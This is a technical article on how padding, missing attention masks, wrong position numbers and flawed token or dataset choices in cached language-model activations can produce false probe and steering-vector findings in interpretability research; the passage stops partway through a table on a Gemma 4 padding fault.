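# Information leakage in activation caches as a source of false interpretability findings

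## How activations are cached, and what counts as a leak

Information leakage in activation caches is a class of experimental error in the study of large language models. To predict the next word, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such models, save these activations to memory or disk and analyse them afterwards. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether the activations carry some property of the text, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. They may also compute a steering vector, a direction that they add to the model's activations to change its output. The findings can be false when the saved activations or their labels carry information that would be missing when the model is in use. For example, a probe meant to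 detect lies may respond to the length of the text instead, so it can score almost perfectly in the laboratory and then fail on lies of unusual length.

### One sentence through a decoder model

GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a decoder-only transformer, like most current chat systems. The tutorial *what are attention masks* runs it on the words "It will rain in the". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, giving 1026, 481, 6290, 287 and 262. The model looks up a vector for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. Each layer in turn then updates all five vectors.

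Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is a plain sum, the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it, and it holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In notation close to that of Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the activation at token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

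$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Only attention carries information from one token to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a "value" vector for every token, takes a weighted sum of these, and adds a projection of the sum to the residual stream at token $t$:

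$$\text{head}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, W_V\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad A_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

$W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The query $q_t$ and the key $k_j$ are two further projections of the residual stream, each $d_k$ numbers long. The weights $A_{tj}$ are positive and add up to 1.

The limit $j \le t$ under the sums is the causal mask: a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. "Rain" is the third token, so its weights fall on "It", "will" and "rain", and "in" and "the" get zero. This has a consequence for the whole stack of layers. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position. A layer builds the new vector at $t$ out of the old vectors at 1 to $t$, so if those depended on nothing later than $t$, neither does the new one. Carrying the argument up through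 the layers gives

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F^{(\ell)}(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens and $F^{(\ell)}$ is fixed once training is over. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, rely on the same property. "It will rain in the morning" and "It will rain in the Sahara" have the same activation at "rain", up to rounding.

To predict the next token, the model converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. This is one reason researchers so often read activations at the last token of a prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that this position has access to every earlier token, and that the model has to produce the next token from that position's vector alone.

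### Saving activations in batches

Saving activations takes very little code. TransformerLens, an open-source library for this kind of work, can cache any internal activation of more than 9,000 models, and one command returns the model's predictions together with the cache. The complications come from speed. Running texts one at a time is slow, so researchers run many at once in a batch, and a batch is a rectangular array whose rows must all have the same length. Shorter texts therefore get filler, called padding tokens. The tutorial's batch of three looks like this, with eight slots per row:

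| Tokens in slots 0 to 7 | Attention mask | Position numbers of the real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| pad pad pad It will rain in the | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 2 3 4 |
| I want to eat a big bowl of | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 |
| pad pad pad pad pad My dog is | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 2 |

The attention mask is a second array with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. Where it holds a 0, the model drops that slot from the sums over $j$ above. The causal mask already hides right padding from the real tokens, because that padding comes after them. Left padding, which is used here, comes before the real tokens, so only the attention mask keeps it out. Left padding is still the usual choice for generating text because, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains, language models are not trained to continue from padding.

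GPT-2 has no padding token, so the tutorial uses the end-of-text token instead. Software then has to distinguish the copies added as padding from those that belong to the text. The mask-building function in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils` module treats an unbroken run of these tokens at the padded end of the row as padding, and any other copy as real text.

Position numbers need the same care. A transformer has no built-in way to track token order. Hugging Face's *Glossary* explains that it identifies each token's place by a number, which the user can supply or leave the software to assign. "My" is in slot 5 of its row, but it is the first word of its text, so its number should be 0, as it would be if the model processed "My dog is" alone.

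The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Saving the residual stream at every slot, before the first layer and after each of the 12, gives 239,616 numbers for these three short texts. A third of them belong to padding, and nothing in the numbers marks which third. Unless the researcher also saves the attention mask, anyone who opens the file later has to know the padding side to find the last real token. That token is always in slot 7 with left padding, but for "My dog is" it is in slot 2 with right padding.

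### Probes and steering vectors

To train a probe, a researcher takes one vector $h_i$ from the cache for each text $i$, usually from a fixed layer and the last token, and pairs it with a label $z_i$, which is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. A linear probe gives each text a score, and a standard function turns the score into a probability:

$$s_i = w \cdot h_i + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

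Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the labels of the training texts as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model's own weights don't change. The researcher then uses the probe to score texts that were not in the training set.

A common summary of those scores is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6, and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show what information a probe uses to rank the examples.

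A steering vector needs even less machinery. In the recipe that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out, the researcher collects $N$ prompts, each with one response that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and averages the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right) = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two groups' mean activations, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength at inference. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts Activation Addition with Contrastive Activation Addition. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, using activations from the last token, and adds the resulting vector at every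 token during generation. Other methods don't pair prompts. For example, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the mean activations of two separate sets of prompts.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, including those unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose an incidental feature, such as a closing question mark, shifts activations by a vector $u$ and occurs in 90% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones. Then $v$ contains $0.7u$ in addition to the behaviour's contribution. Pairing responses to the same prompt cancels what the two responses share, but doesn't remove features that correlate with the behaviour across pairs.

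### A definition

Data leakage is an old concept in machine learning, but according to *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), the literature lacks a formal definition of it. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, restates an influential definition by Kaufman and colleagues, under which leakage occurs when the data contain information about the target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, instead define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data, and that is absent from the population the scientific claim is about.

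Activation caches need both ideas. A leak, in what follows, is any route by which cached activations predict a label through information that is absent, or no longer tied to the label, in the use that the finding is about. The last clause matters, because the same probe can be sound for one claim and not for another. If all the true statements in a dataset come from an encyclopedia, a probe that recognises encyclopedia prose is good evidence that the model represents genre and poor evidence that it represents truth. (Privacy researchers use "leakage" differently, for the recovery of private text from activations.)

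The causal mask makes part of this definition exact. Let $Z$ be the label and let $I(Z; h \mid x)$ stand for the information that $h$ gives about $Z$ to someone who already knows $x$. Since $h_t$ is a fixed function of the tokens up to $t$,

$$I(Z;\, h_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = 0$$

Anyone who has those tokens and the model's weights can compute the activation, so learning it adds nothing. This holds even for a label such as "the model will get this question wrong". Now suppose that the vector in the cache, $\hat h_t$, also depends on something else, $u$: the amount of padding, the other texts in the batch, or words that come after the moment of prediction. Then

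$$I(Z;\, \hat h_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) \;\le\; I(Z;\, u \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the left side is above zero, someone computed the activation incorrectly or read it from the wrong place. The inequality also shows that such a fault is harmless to the finding when $u$ is unrelated to the label, because the error in the cached vectors is then noise and can only make a probe worse.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model without a causal mask. They proved that, under a mild assumption, its activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the sentence itself, so it is pointless to search the activations for information that the text lacks. A probe can still show that the model has made some information easier to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging the field to define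 "easier" properly.

Comparing scores alone cannot reveal a faulty computation, because how easily a probe extracts information depends on the probe and the amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT's activations held slightly less information about Basque parts of speech than fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory the true difference cannot be negative; the estimate was negative because the training set was finite. A probe on activations can also beat a classifier on the raw text when nothing is faulty. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) develops a measure for limited data under which processing a text can add information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of what activations offer beyond a baseline such as the identity of the word. A positive value on this measure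 is normal, because the baseline holds less information than the full text and the measure counts only what the probe can use. Finding a faulty computation requires comparing the cached vectors with vectors freshly computed from the text alone.

### Four kinds of leak

In a *computation leak*, the cached activation differs from the one the model would compute in use. Suppose a researcher caches praise and complaints in one left-padded batch without an attention mask. The complaints are longer, so the praise gets more padding, which changes its activations. A probe can then separate the two classes by the amount of padding. Differences in software settings could cause the same problem. The current version of TransformerLens keeps a model's original weights, while the older version rescaled and centred them by default, which changes the activations. If someone cached the positive examples with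 one version and the negative examples with the other, a probe could separate them accurately by detecting which version was used.

In a *selection leak*, every cached vector is correct, but the choice of which token to read reveals the label. Suppose a researcher wants a probe that warns, partway through a written solution to a mathematics problem, that the final answer will be wrong. In wrong solutions she reads the token just before the first error, and in correct solutions, which have no first error, she reads the last token. The probe can then separate the two groups just by distinguishing the middle of a solution from its end. This way of choosing tokens is unavailable when the probe is in use, because nobody knows in advance where the first error will fall.

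In a *dataset leak*, the activations and the choice of token are correct, but the researcher draws the wrong inference from them. For example, they might copy true statements from an encyclopedia and make false ones by inserting "not". A probe that detects "not" has an AUROC of 1 on this dataset, but 0.5 on statements where "not" is equally common among the true and the false. Recomputing the cache would not change these results, because the model does represent the word.

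Activations contain plenty of information that can leak in this way. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder models two different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts word for word from GPT-2's last-layer activations in their most thorough setting. So if a dataset's labels correlate with wording, length or punctuation, the activations contain those features too, and they are probably among the easier things for a linear probe to find.

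A *split leak* arises when the training and test sets overlap. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 questions about 50 news articles, each labelled by whether its article is satire. A random split puts questions about the same article in both sets. The probe can then score well on the test questions by recognising the articles, without learning anything about satire. Kapoor and Narayanan count such dependence as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence, so the split would be acceptable for a claim about these 50 articles alone.

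Sharma measured the effect of the crudest version of this mistake on tabular data. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set raised the AUROC by an average of 1.52 percentage points over eight datasets. Logistic regression, the usual form of a linear probe, gained only 0.65 points, but the dataset with the most features (150) gained 4.82 points across all the classifiers. Using the test rows only to rescale the features had almost no effect. It is unclear how far these results carry over to activations. Activations have many more features than Sharma's tables, which should make leaked examples easier to recognize, but two questions about one article are not exact copies.

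### Two older objections to probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews two other problems that critics of probing raised well before leaks in activation caches got much attention. The first is that a probe may memorise its training labels. A linear probe trained on 500 texts, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, can normally fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers guard against this with held-out texts, simpler probes, and control tasks, which train the probe on random labels. Held-out texts don't expose a dataset leak, because new examples from the same flawed dataset contain the same cue, and a simple probe can still learn a simple cue. Unlike memorising, a leak is usually not a fault of the probe, which has correctly found the best available predictor.

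The other objection is that a model may not use what a probe can decode. Belinkov notes that a probe shows a correlation between activations and a label, but not whether the model uses the property in its predictions. The standard remedy is to intervene on the activations and observe the output. This tests whether the model uses what the probe found, but leaks raise the prior question of whether the probe found the property named in the claim. The model may rely heavily on a leaked cue. For example, adding the steering vector from the dataset of "not" sentences to a model's activations may well change its output, because negation matters a great deal in predicting text, but the change would not be evidence that the vector represents falsehood.

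## Padding tokens that the model was allowed to read

The easiest way to produce a computation leak is to leave out the attention mask. A tokenizer returns the token IDs and the mask as separate arrays, and the model will run on the token IDs alone. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* demonstrates the effect with a BERT classifier and a one-token text. The classifier's scores for its two classes are −0.1008 and −0.4061. With five padding tokens after the text and no mask, the scores become 0.1317 and −0.1683. Adding the mask restores the original scores. Hugging Face calls this a "silent error" because the faulty run finishes normally and returns output of the right shape.

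The library does not work out the mask for itself. In BERT's source code, a missing mask becomes an array of ones, which marks every slot as real text. A user who had assumed otherwise found this code and started a forum thread in 2022, *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?* The reply confirmed the user's reading and added that most models have no record of which token is padding. Hugging Face says it leaves the mask to the user because some models have no padding token and some people want the model to attend to padding.

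It is hard to tell how often this goes wrong. *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) classified 555 software faults that developers had reported on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums. Of these, 292 were specific to attention, and masking was the largest category of attention faults, at 25%. About a fifth of the attention faults were silent. Padding masks that let a model attend to invalid tokens made up 13% of one group of mask faults, or only three or four cases. But bug reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because someone has to notice a fault before reporting it. A researcher who only saves activations may never look at the model's output, where the damage would be easiest to see.

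### When padding and end-of-text are the same token

Many models come without a padding token. The source code listing *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that TransformerLens then uses the end-of-text token, as the GPT-2 tutorial did. The function that turns text into tokens also keeps only the token numbers and discards the tokenizer's mask, so the library has to rebuild the mask from the runs of end-of-text tokens.

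TransformerLens masks padding tokens automatically on ordinary runs. But according to its documentation, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the user has to supply the mask when a left-padded run starts at a middle layer. Researchers start at a middle layer when they edit saved activations and want to see how the edits affect the later layers. So the original cache could be correct while the intervention meant to confirm the finding lets the model attend to padding tokens.

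GPT-2's end-of-text token can serve as both padding and the start-of-text marker, so a left-padded row can open with a run of identical tokens, of which only the last is real. Software that rebuilds the mask can therefore miscount the padding. If it counts one token too few, the model attends to filler, and if it counts one too many, the model can't attend to the start token. Losing the start token matters because, according to the TransformerLens documentation, attention heads often put spare weight on the first position.

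Hugging Face's own checks have also produced errors by relying on token numbers. A code change from early 2026, SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, addressed warnings about right padding in prompts that had none. Qwen3's padding token also serves as another special token, and the check treated it as padding even when it was serving that other purpose. The check now uses the attention mask when one is available.

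The cleaner solution is to pad with a symbol that never occurs in text. Hugging Face notes that the original Llama 2 code marked padding with −1, which is not the ID of any token. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) pads with a reserved token or the "unknown word" token, because the training loss skips padding and a model that saw end-of-text only as padding would never learn to stop. A reserved token also helps with caching, since anyone can later recover the mask from the token IDs.

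### What visible padding does to attention

Take one attention head at a real token $t$, with $m$ padding tokens to its left. Write $s_j$ for the score $q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ and $v_j$ for the value vector of token $j$. Let $Z_R$ be the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the real tokens up to $t$, and $Z_P$ the same sum over the padding. With a correct mask, the head's weighted sum of values is

$$y = \frac{1}{Z_R} \sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j} v_j$$

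Without the mask, the padding enters both the sum and the normalising constant:

$$y' = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{p \in P} e^{s_p} v_p}{Z_R + Z_P} = (1-\rho)\,y + \rho\,\bar v_P, \qquad \rho = \frac{Z_P}{Z_R + Z_P}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of attention on padding, and $\bar v_P$ is the weighted average of the padding's value vectors. Every real token loses the same fraction of its weight, and the output moves from $y$ towards $\bar v_P$ by $\rho\,\lVert \bar v_P - y \rVert$.

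Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, use this formula to bound the damage. If no value vector is longer than $C$, and the highest-scoring real token beats the highest-scoring padding token by $\Delta$, then

$$\lVert y' - y \rVert \;\le\; 2C\rho \;\le\; 2C\,m\,e^{-\Delta}$$

The share of attention that padding receives depends heavily on the gap between its scores and those of the real tokens. Suppose that one real token receives nearly all the attention that goes to real tokens, and that every padding token has the same score. With a gap of 5, three padding tokens receive 2% of the attention and 128 receive 46%. With a gap of 10, even 128 receive only 0.6%. The bound covers only a single head in a single layer. The next layer computes its scores from vectors that the padding has already changed, so the error can grow or shrink in later layers.

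In a decoder model, this problem affects only left padding, because the causal mask stops real tokens from attending to right padding. BERT has no causal mask, so its real tokens can attend to unmasked padding on either side.

Other architectures need different precautions. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) describes a model that has no attention and instead carries a running state from one token to the next. Left padding would enter that state, so the developers set the hidden states at padding tokens to zero before and after the model's convolution step. *VoidPadding* (2026) reports that end-of-text padding is visible in normal use to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out words and have no causal mask. Hiding the padding from such a model could be a mistake, since a cache should match what the model computes in use.

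### A test on ten chat models

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, measured how far visible padding moves activations in practice. They tested four Llama models, two Gemma models and four Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Before each prompt they put $k$ padding tokens, with $k$ running from 0 through 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to 128, and they supplied a mask that marked all of these as real. For 128 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset they then computed

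$$\delta_{(k)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \cos\!\left(x^{\ell},\, x^{\ell}_{(k)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $N$ is the number of layers, and $x^{\ell}$ and $x^{\ell}_{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ without and with padding. A value of 1 means that padding did not change the direction of the activations in any layer.

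The similarity dropped significantly in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and changed less in the other six models. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that newer Llama models handle padding better and that smaller Qwen models handle it worse. This fits the results, but they tested very few models of each kind. The fault was obvious in Llama-2-7B's output. When asked "Are you a human?" with 8 padding tokens, it gave an empty response, and with 16 it gave a string of fragments and zeros.

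The Gemma models were affected least, and the paper doesn't explain why. By the formula above, either the padding received little attention in a given head, or its value vectors were close to what the head would have produced without padding. Measuring $\rho$ for each head would help distinguish these cases. The choice of padding token may also matter, since a model without one, such as Llama 2, needs a substitute that it may have learned to treat as meaningful.

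Gemma's resilience doesn't make its caches safe. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length. A linear probe can pick up the shift if it is consistent from text to text and large compared with the texts' natural spread in some direction. An average of cosines over all layers doesn't measure either property.

Himelstein and colleagues also examined the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Earlier work had linked this direction to whether the model refuses a request. They computed it without padding and again for each amount of padding, then averaged the cosine similarity between the padded and unpadded directions over the layers. The direction drifted in much the same way as the activations. They find this unsurprising, because the direction is computed from activations.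 But a difference of means cancels any shift that the two groups share, so padding that moved every prompt by the same vector would have left the refusal direction unchanged. The padding must therefore have moved harmful and harmless prompts differently, on average, although both got the same amount.

The two groups nevertheless stayed about as distinct as before. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well they cluster, fell slightly in most models and had no clear relationship with the amount of padding. A probe trained and tested with the same padding might therefore work well enough, but a direction computed with padding would fit the unpadded model less well.

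Every prompt in a given run got the same number of padding tokens, so that number carried no information about whether a prompt was harmful. The experiment shows a shift in activations but does not yet show a label leak, which would require the amount of padding to differ between the classes.

### From a shift to a leak

In ordinary batches, the amount of padding often differs between classes. In a left-padded batch of width $T$, a text of $n$ tokens gets $T - n$ padding tokens, so visible padding makes the text's length easier to read from its activations. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of complaints and notes of praise, with mean lengths of 60 and 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 10 for each. If the lengths are normally distributed, the best rule based on length labels any text over 50 tokens a complaint. This cut-off is one standard deviation from each mean, so the rule is right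 84% of the time. In general, if the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, length alone gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$ and an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap between mean lengths, in standard deviations | Accuracy from length alone | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |

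These figures are rough because real lengths are usually skewed. Still, an AUROC of 0.92 would look like a good result for many probes, and here a probe can reach it without any information about what the text means.

Correct activations also carry some information about length, since the model has to track each token's position, but padding makes that information more accessible. While $\rho$ is small, it is roughly proportional to the number of padding tokens, so each additional one moves the head's output a similar distance towards $\bar v_P$. If that direction is similar across texts, length becomes nearly linear in the activations, the form a linear probe can read most easily. Padding also gives the activations at early tokens information about how many tokens come later, which the causal mask would normally hide.

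Fixing the mask removes the extra help that padding gives a probe, but length still correlates with the label. That correlation is a dataset leak, and a probe may still find it. If all the texts are padded to the same width, the padding adds no information about the label beyond what the full text contains, because the amount of padding can be calculated from the number of tokens in the text.

Visible padding can reveal the class if the researcher caches each class in its own batches. This is an easy mistake because the simplest script saves activations for all the positive examples and then for all the negative ones. Suppose both classes contain the three-token text "My dog is", the longest positive text has 20 tokens, the longest negative text has 40, and each class fits into one batch. "My dog is" then gets 17 padding tokens as a positive example and 37 as a negative one. The words are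 identical, so a correct cache would hold the same vector for both. If the model can read the padding, the two vectors differ, and the difference reveals the class.

Matching the average lengths of the classes does not prevent the leak, because each batch is padded to the length of its longest text. A single outlier of 200 tokens gives every other text in its batch far more padding. Using many small batches would weaken the leak, since padded lengths would vary within each class and overlap between classes, but it would persist wherever one class tends to have longer outliers.

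As with a dataset leak, testing the probe on held-out texts from the same cache doesn't expose the problem. But in practice, people would probably run the probe on one text at a time, without padding. It might then often predict whichever label was associated with less padding during training.

A forum post, *Hosted inference ignores attention mask resulting in wrong predictions*, describes a similar symptom in a fine-tuned text classifier. The model had over 95% accuracy after training, but it seemed to predict the same label every time when its creator ran it on Hugging Face's hosted service. The creator reproduced this locally by leaving out the attention mask. The mask was missing only in use, not in training, so no leak had inflated the accuracy, but the two faults would be hard to tell apart from the model's behavior alone.

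Steering vectors inherit the error directly. If padding shifts the positive group's mean by $s^{+}$ and the negative group's by $s^{-}$, then the cached difference is

$$\hat v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} + (s^{+} - s^{-})$$

With equal padding, the last bracket may be small, although the refusal-direction results suggest it isn't zero. With class-by-class caching, it also contains the effect of 20 additional padding tokens, so adding $\hat v$ to the model would partly have the same effect as changing the padding.

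The strength of these leaks in real caches is still unknown. Himelstein and colleagues did not train probes or give the two classes different amounts of padding. The arithmetic shows how much the padding could reveal, but how much of that a probe recovers depends on the model, the layer and the number of examples.

### Reading the padding itself

Even with a correct mask, the cache still holds a vector for every padding slot, and two common operations can pick these vectors up.

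One way to read a padding token by mistake is to take the last column of the batch. This column is correct with left padding, where every text ends in the last slot. But TransformerLens and most Hugging Face tokenizers pad on the right by default, so the last column holds a real token's activation only for the longest texts in the batch. For the others, it holds the activation of a padding token, which the model would never compute if it ran on the text alone.

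The mistake is hard to spot because a padding token on the right can attend to the whole text before it, so a probe trained on its vector may still score respectably. Padding can also inflate the score. If a researcher cuts off all texts at 512 tokens, and most texts in one class reach that limit while few in the other do, the last column contains mostly real words for the first class and mostly end-of-text tokens for the second. The probe can then separate the classes by recognising the end-of-text token.

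Another shortcut, counting the ones in the mask and subtracting one, gives the correct slot with right padding but the wrong one with left padding. In the tutorial's left-padded batch, "My dog is" occupies slots 5 to 7, but the shortcut gives slot 2, which is padding. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the last slot where the mask is 1, which works with padding on either side.

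The other operation is averaging. Instead of choosing one token, researchers sometimes represent a text by the mean of its activations. If the average runs over all $T$ slots, then

$$\bar h = \frac{n}{T}\,\bar h_{\text{real}} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right) \bar h_{\text{pad}}$$

In a batch padded to $T = 100$ tokens, padding makes up 40% of the average for a 60-token text and 60% for a 40-token text. The weight on padding is an exact linear function of text length, whereas with a missing mask it depends on attention scores, so averaging over padding could leak length even more cleanly. Caching each class separately makes the leak worse, as before, because $T$ then depends on the label.

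Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how much such errors affect text classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2. They rearranged batches without changing the texts or the batch shape, and checked whether the predicted labels changed. Rules that located the correct token, or averaged over real tokens only, changed none of 64 labels in either model. Reading a fixed last column changed 3 of 64 in BERT. Averaging over padding changed 28 of 64 in GPT-2, and reading a fixed first column changed all 64 when the padding moved from one side to the other. These were full classifiers, not probes on saved activations, but a probe has the same problem because it also scores a vector taken from a particular position or average.

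Kasa and colleagues also proved that, in exact arithmetic, padding leaves a classifier's scores unchanged if the mask excludes padding from every attention and averaging step, the scores come from the same real token, and the position numbers introduce no difference of their own. For averages, this means adding up the vectors of the real tokens and dividing by the number of real tokens, $n$. Setting the padding vectors to zero but dividing by the padded length, $T$, multiplies each average by $n/T$, so the length of the text can still be read from the size of the vector.

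## Wrong position numbers and results that depend on the batch

Kasa and colleagues' proof assumes that padding does not change the real tokens' position numbers. A correct attention mask does not guarantee this. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi gave GPT-2 the text "Hello, my dog is cute", and the model continued with a sentence about a puppy. When wangkuiyi added four padding tokens on the left and marked them with zeros in the mask, GPT-2 just repeated "hello". A reply traced the change to the position numbers. "Hello" should have stayed at position 0, but the padding had moved it to 4.

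In *Transformers*, Hugging Face's model library, GPT-2 numbers the slots of a row from 0 upwards unless the caller supplies other numbers. In *Batch generation with GPT2*, the developer who fixed this for text generation gives the example of two padding tokens followed by "a b c". The default numbers are 0 1 2 3 4, but the three real tokens should have 0 1 2. The fix computes the numbers from the attention mask. If $m_i$ is the mask's entry for slot $i$, the position number at slot $t$ is the running sum of the mask minus one:

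$$p_t = \sum_{i \le t} m_i - 1$$

For "My dog is" with five padding tokens, the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 and its running sum is 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 3. Subtracting 1 gives the real tokens positions 0, 1 and 2, and the padding tokens −1. Software replaces the −1 with a valid position number, and it doesn't matter which one because the mask hides the padding.

The fix applies to `generate()`, the function that produces text. Researchers who save activations usually run the model directly, in which case the library still numbers every slot from 0. The same left-padded batch can therefore produce fluent text through `generate()` while its cache contains wrong position numbers.

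### Absolute and rotary positions

GPT-2 uses absolute positions: it has a learned vector $P$ for each position number and adds it to the token's own vector $E$ before the first layer. With $m$ padding tokens and uncorrected numbers, a real token starts from the wrong sum:

$$h_t^{(0)} = E_{x_t} + P_{p_t + m} \quad\text{instead of}\quad E_{x_t} + P_{p_t}$$

In a left-padded batch of width $T$, the last token of every text gets position number $T-1$. If both classes share a batch, this number is the same for every text, so a probe can't use it to predict the label. But if the researcher caches each class in its own batch, with longest texts of 20 and 40 tokens as before, the last token gets number 19 in every positive example and 39 in every negative one. If all the prompts also end in the same token, as chat prompts often do, the last token's vectors before the first layer take only two values,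 one per class. A probe on these vectors would have an AUROC of 1, and a steering vector computed from them would be exactly $P_{19} - P_{39}$. Pairing the prompts would not cancel this difference, which would arise even though the attention mask is correct.

Most current models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary positions instead. They add nothing to the token's vector. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to the position number, so the score between tokens $t$ and $j$ depends only on the distance between them:

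$$s_{tj} = \frac{(R_{p_t} q_t) \cdot (R_{p_j} k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{q_t \cdot R_{p_j - p_t} k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$. Adding $m$ to both position numbers leaves $p_j - p_t$ unchanged, so a uniform shift has no effect on a rotary model in exact arithmetic, as long as the mask hides the padding.

Real software can fall short of this. In *GPT Neox rotary embedding does not work with padding left*, users discussed a failure in GPT-NeoX, a rotary model, using an example with 256 padding tokens. One user suspected a few lines of the rotation code but wasn't sure they were the root cause. Another noted that this much padding is normal on a server, where a short question may share a batch with a chat of over 1,000 tokens. *Different model.generate() predictions between batched and unbatched/padded token inputs* reports drastically different predictions when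 prompts of unequal length were batched, even though the user had supplied a mask. The affected models included OPT, which has absolute positions, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have rotary ones. The cause is unclear, but a shift in position numbers would not by itself explain the rotary cases.

### The Gemma 4 fault

Results can also depend on padding even when the mask and the position numbers are correct. In *Bug Report* (2026), the Hugging Face user atbolsh documented such a fault in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts images and text. According to Hugging Face, the model cuts an image into patches and projects them into vectors the same size as its word vectors.

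atbolsh used a drawing of coloured squares and a short question about its colours, 282 tokens in all. A second prompt had the same image and a longer question, for a total of 289 tokens, so putting the two in one batch added 7 padding tokens to the first. Unpadded, the model answered the short question in a full sentence. In the batch it returned a caption-like list of rectangles. The change could easily pass for the ordinary variation between a chat model's answers.

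To isolate the cause, atbolsh ran the short prompt by itself with 13 different amounts of padding, and compared the logits with those of the unpadded run. A logit is the model's raw score for one possible next token. Four of the 13 results were:

| Padding tokens | Padded length | Largest change in any logit | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 288 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 289 | 40.19 | 11.58 |
| 8 | 290 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
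| 64 | 346 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

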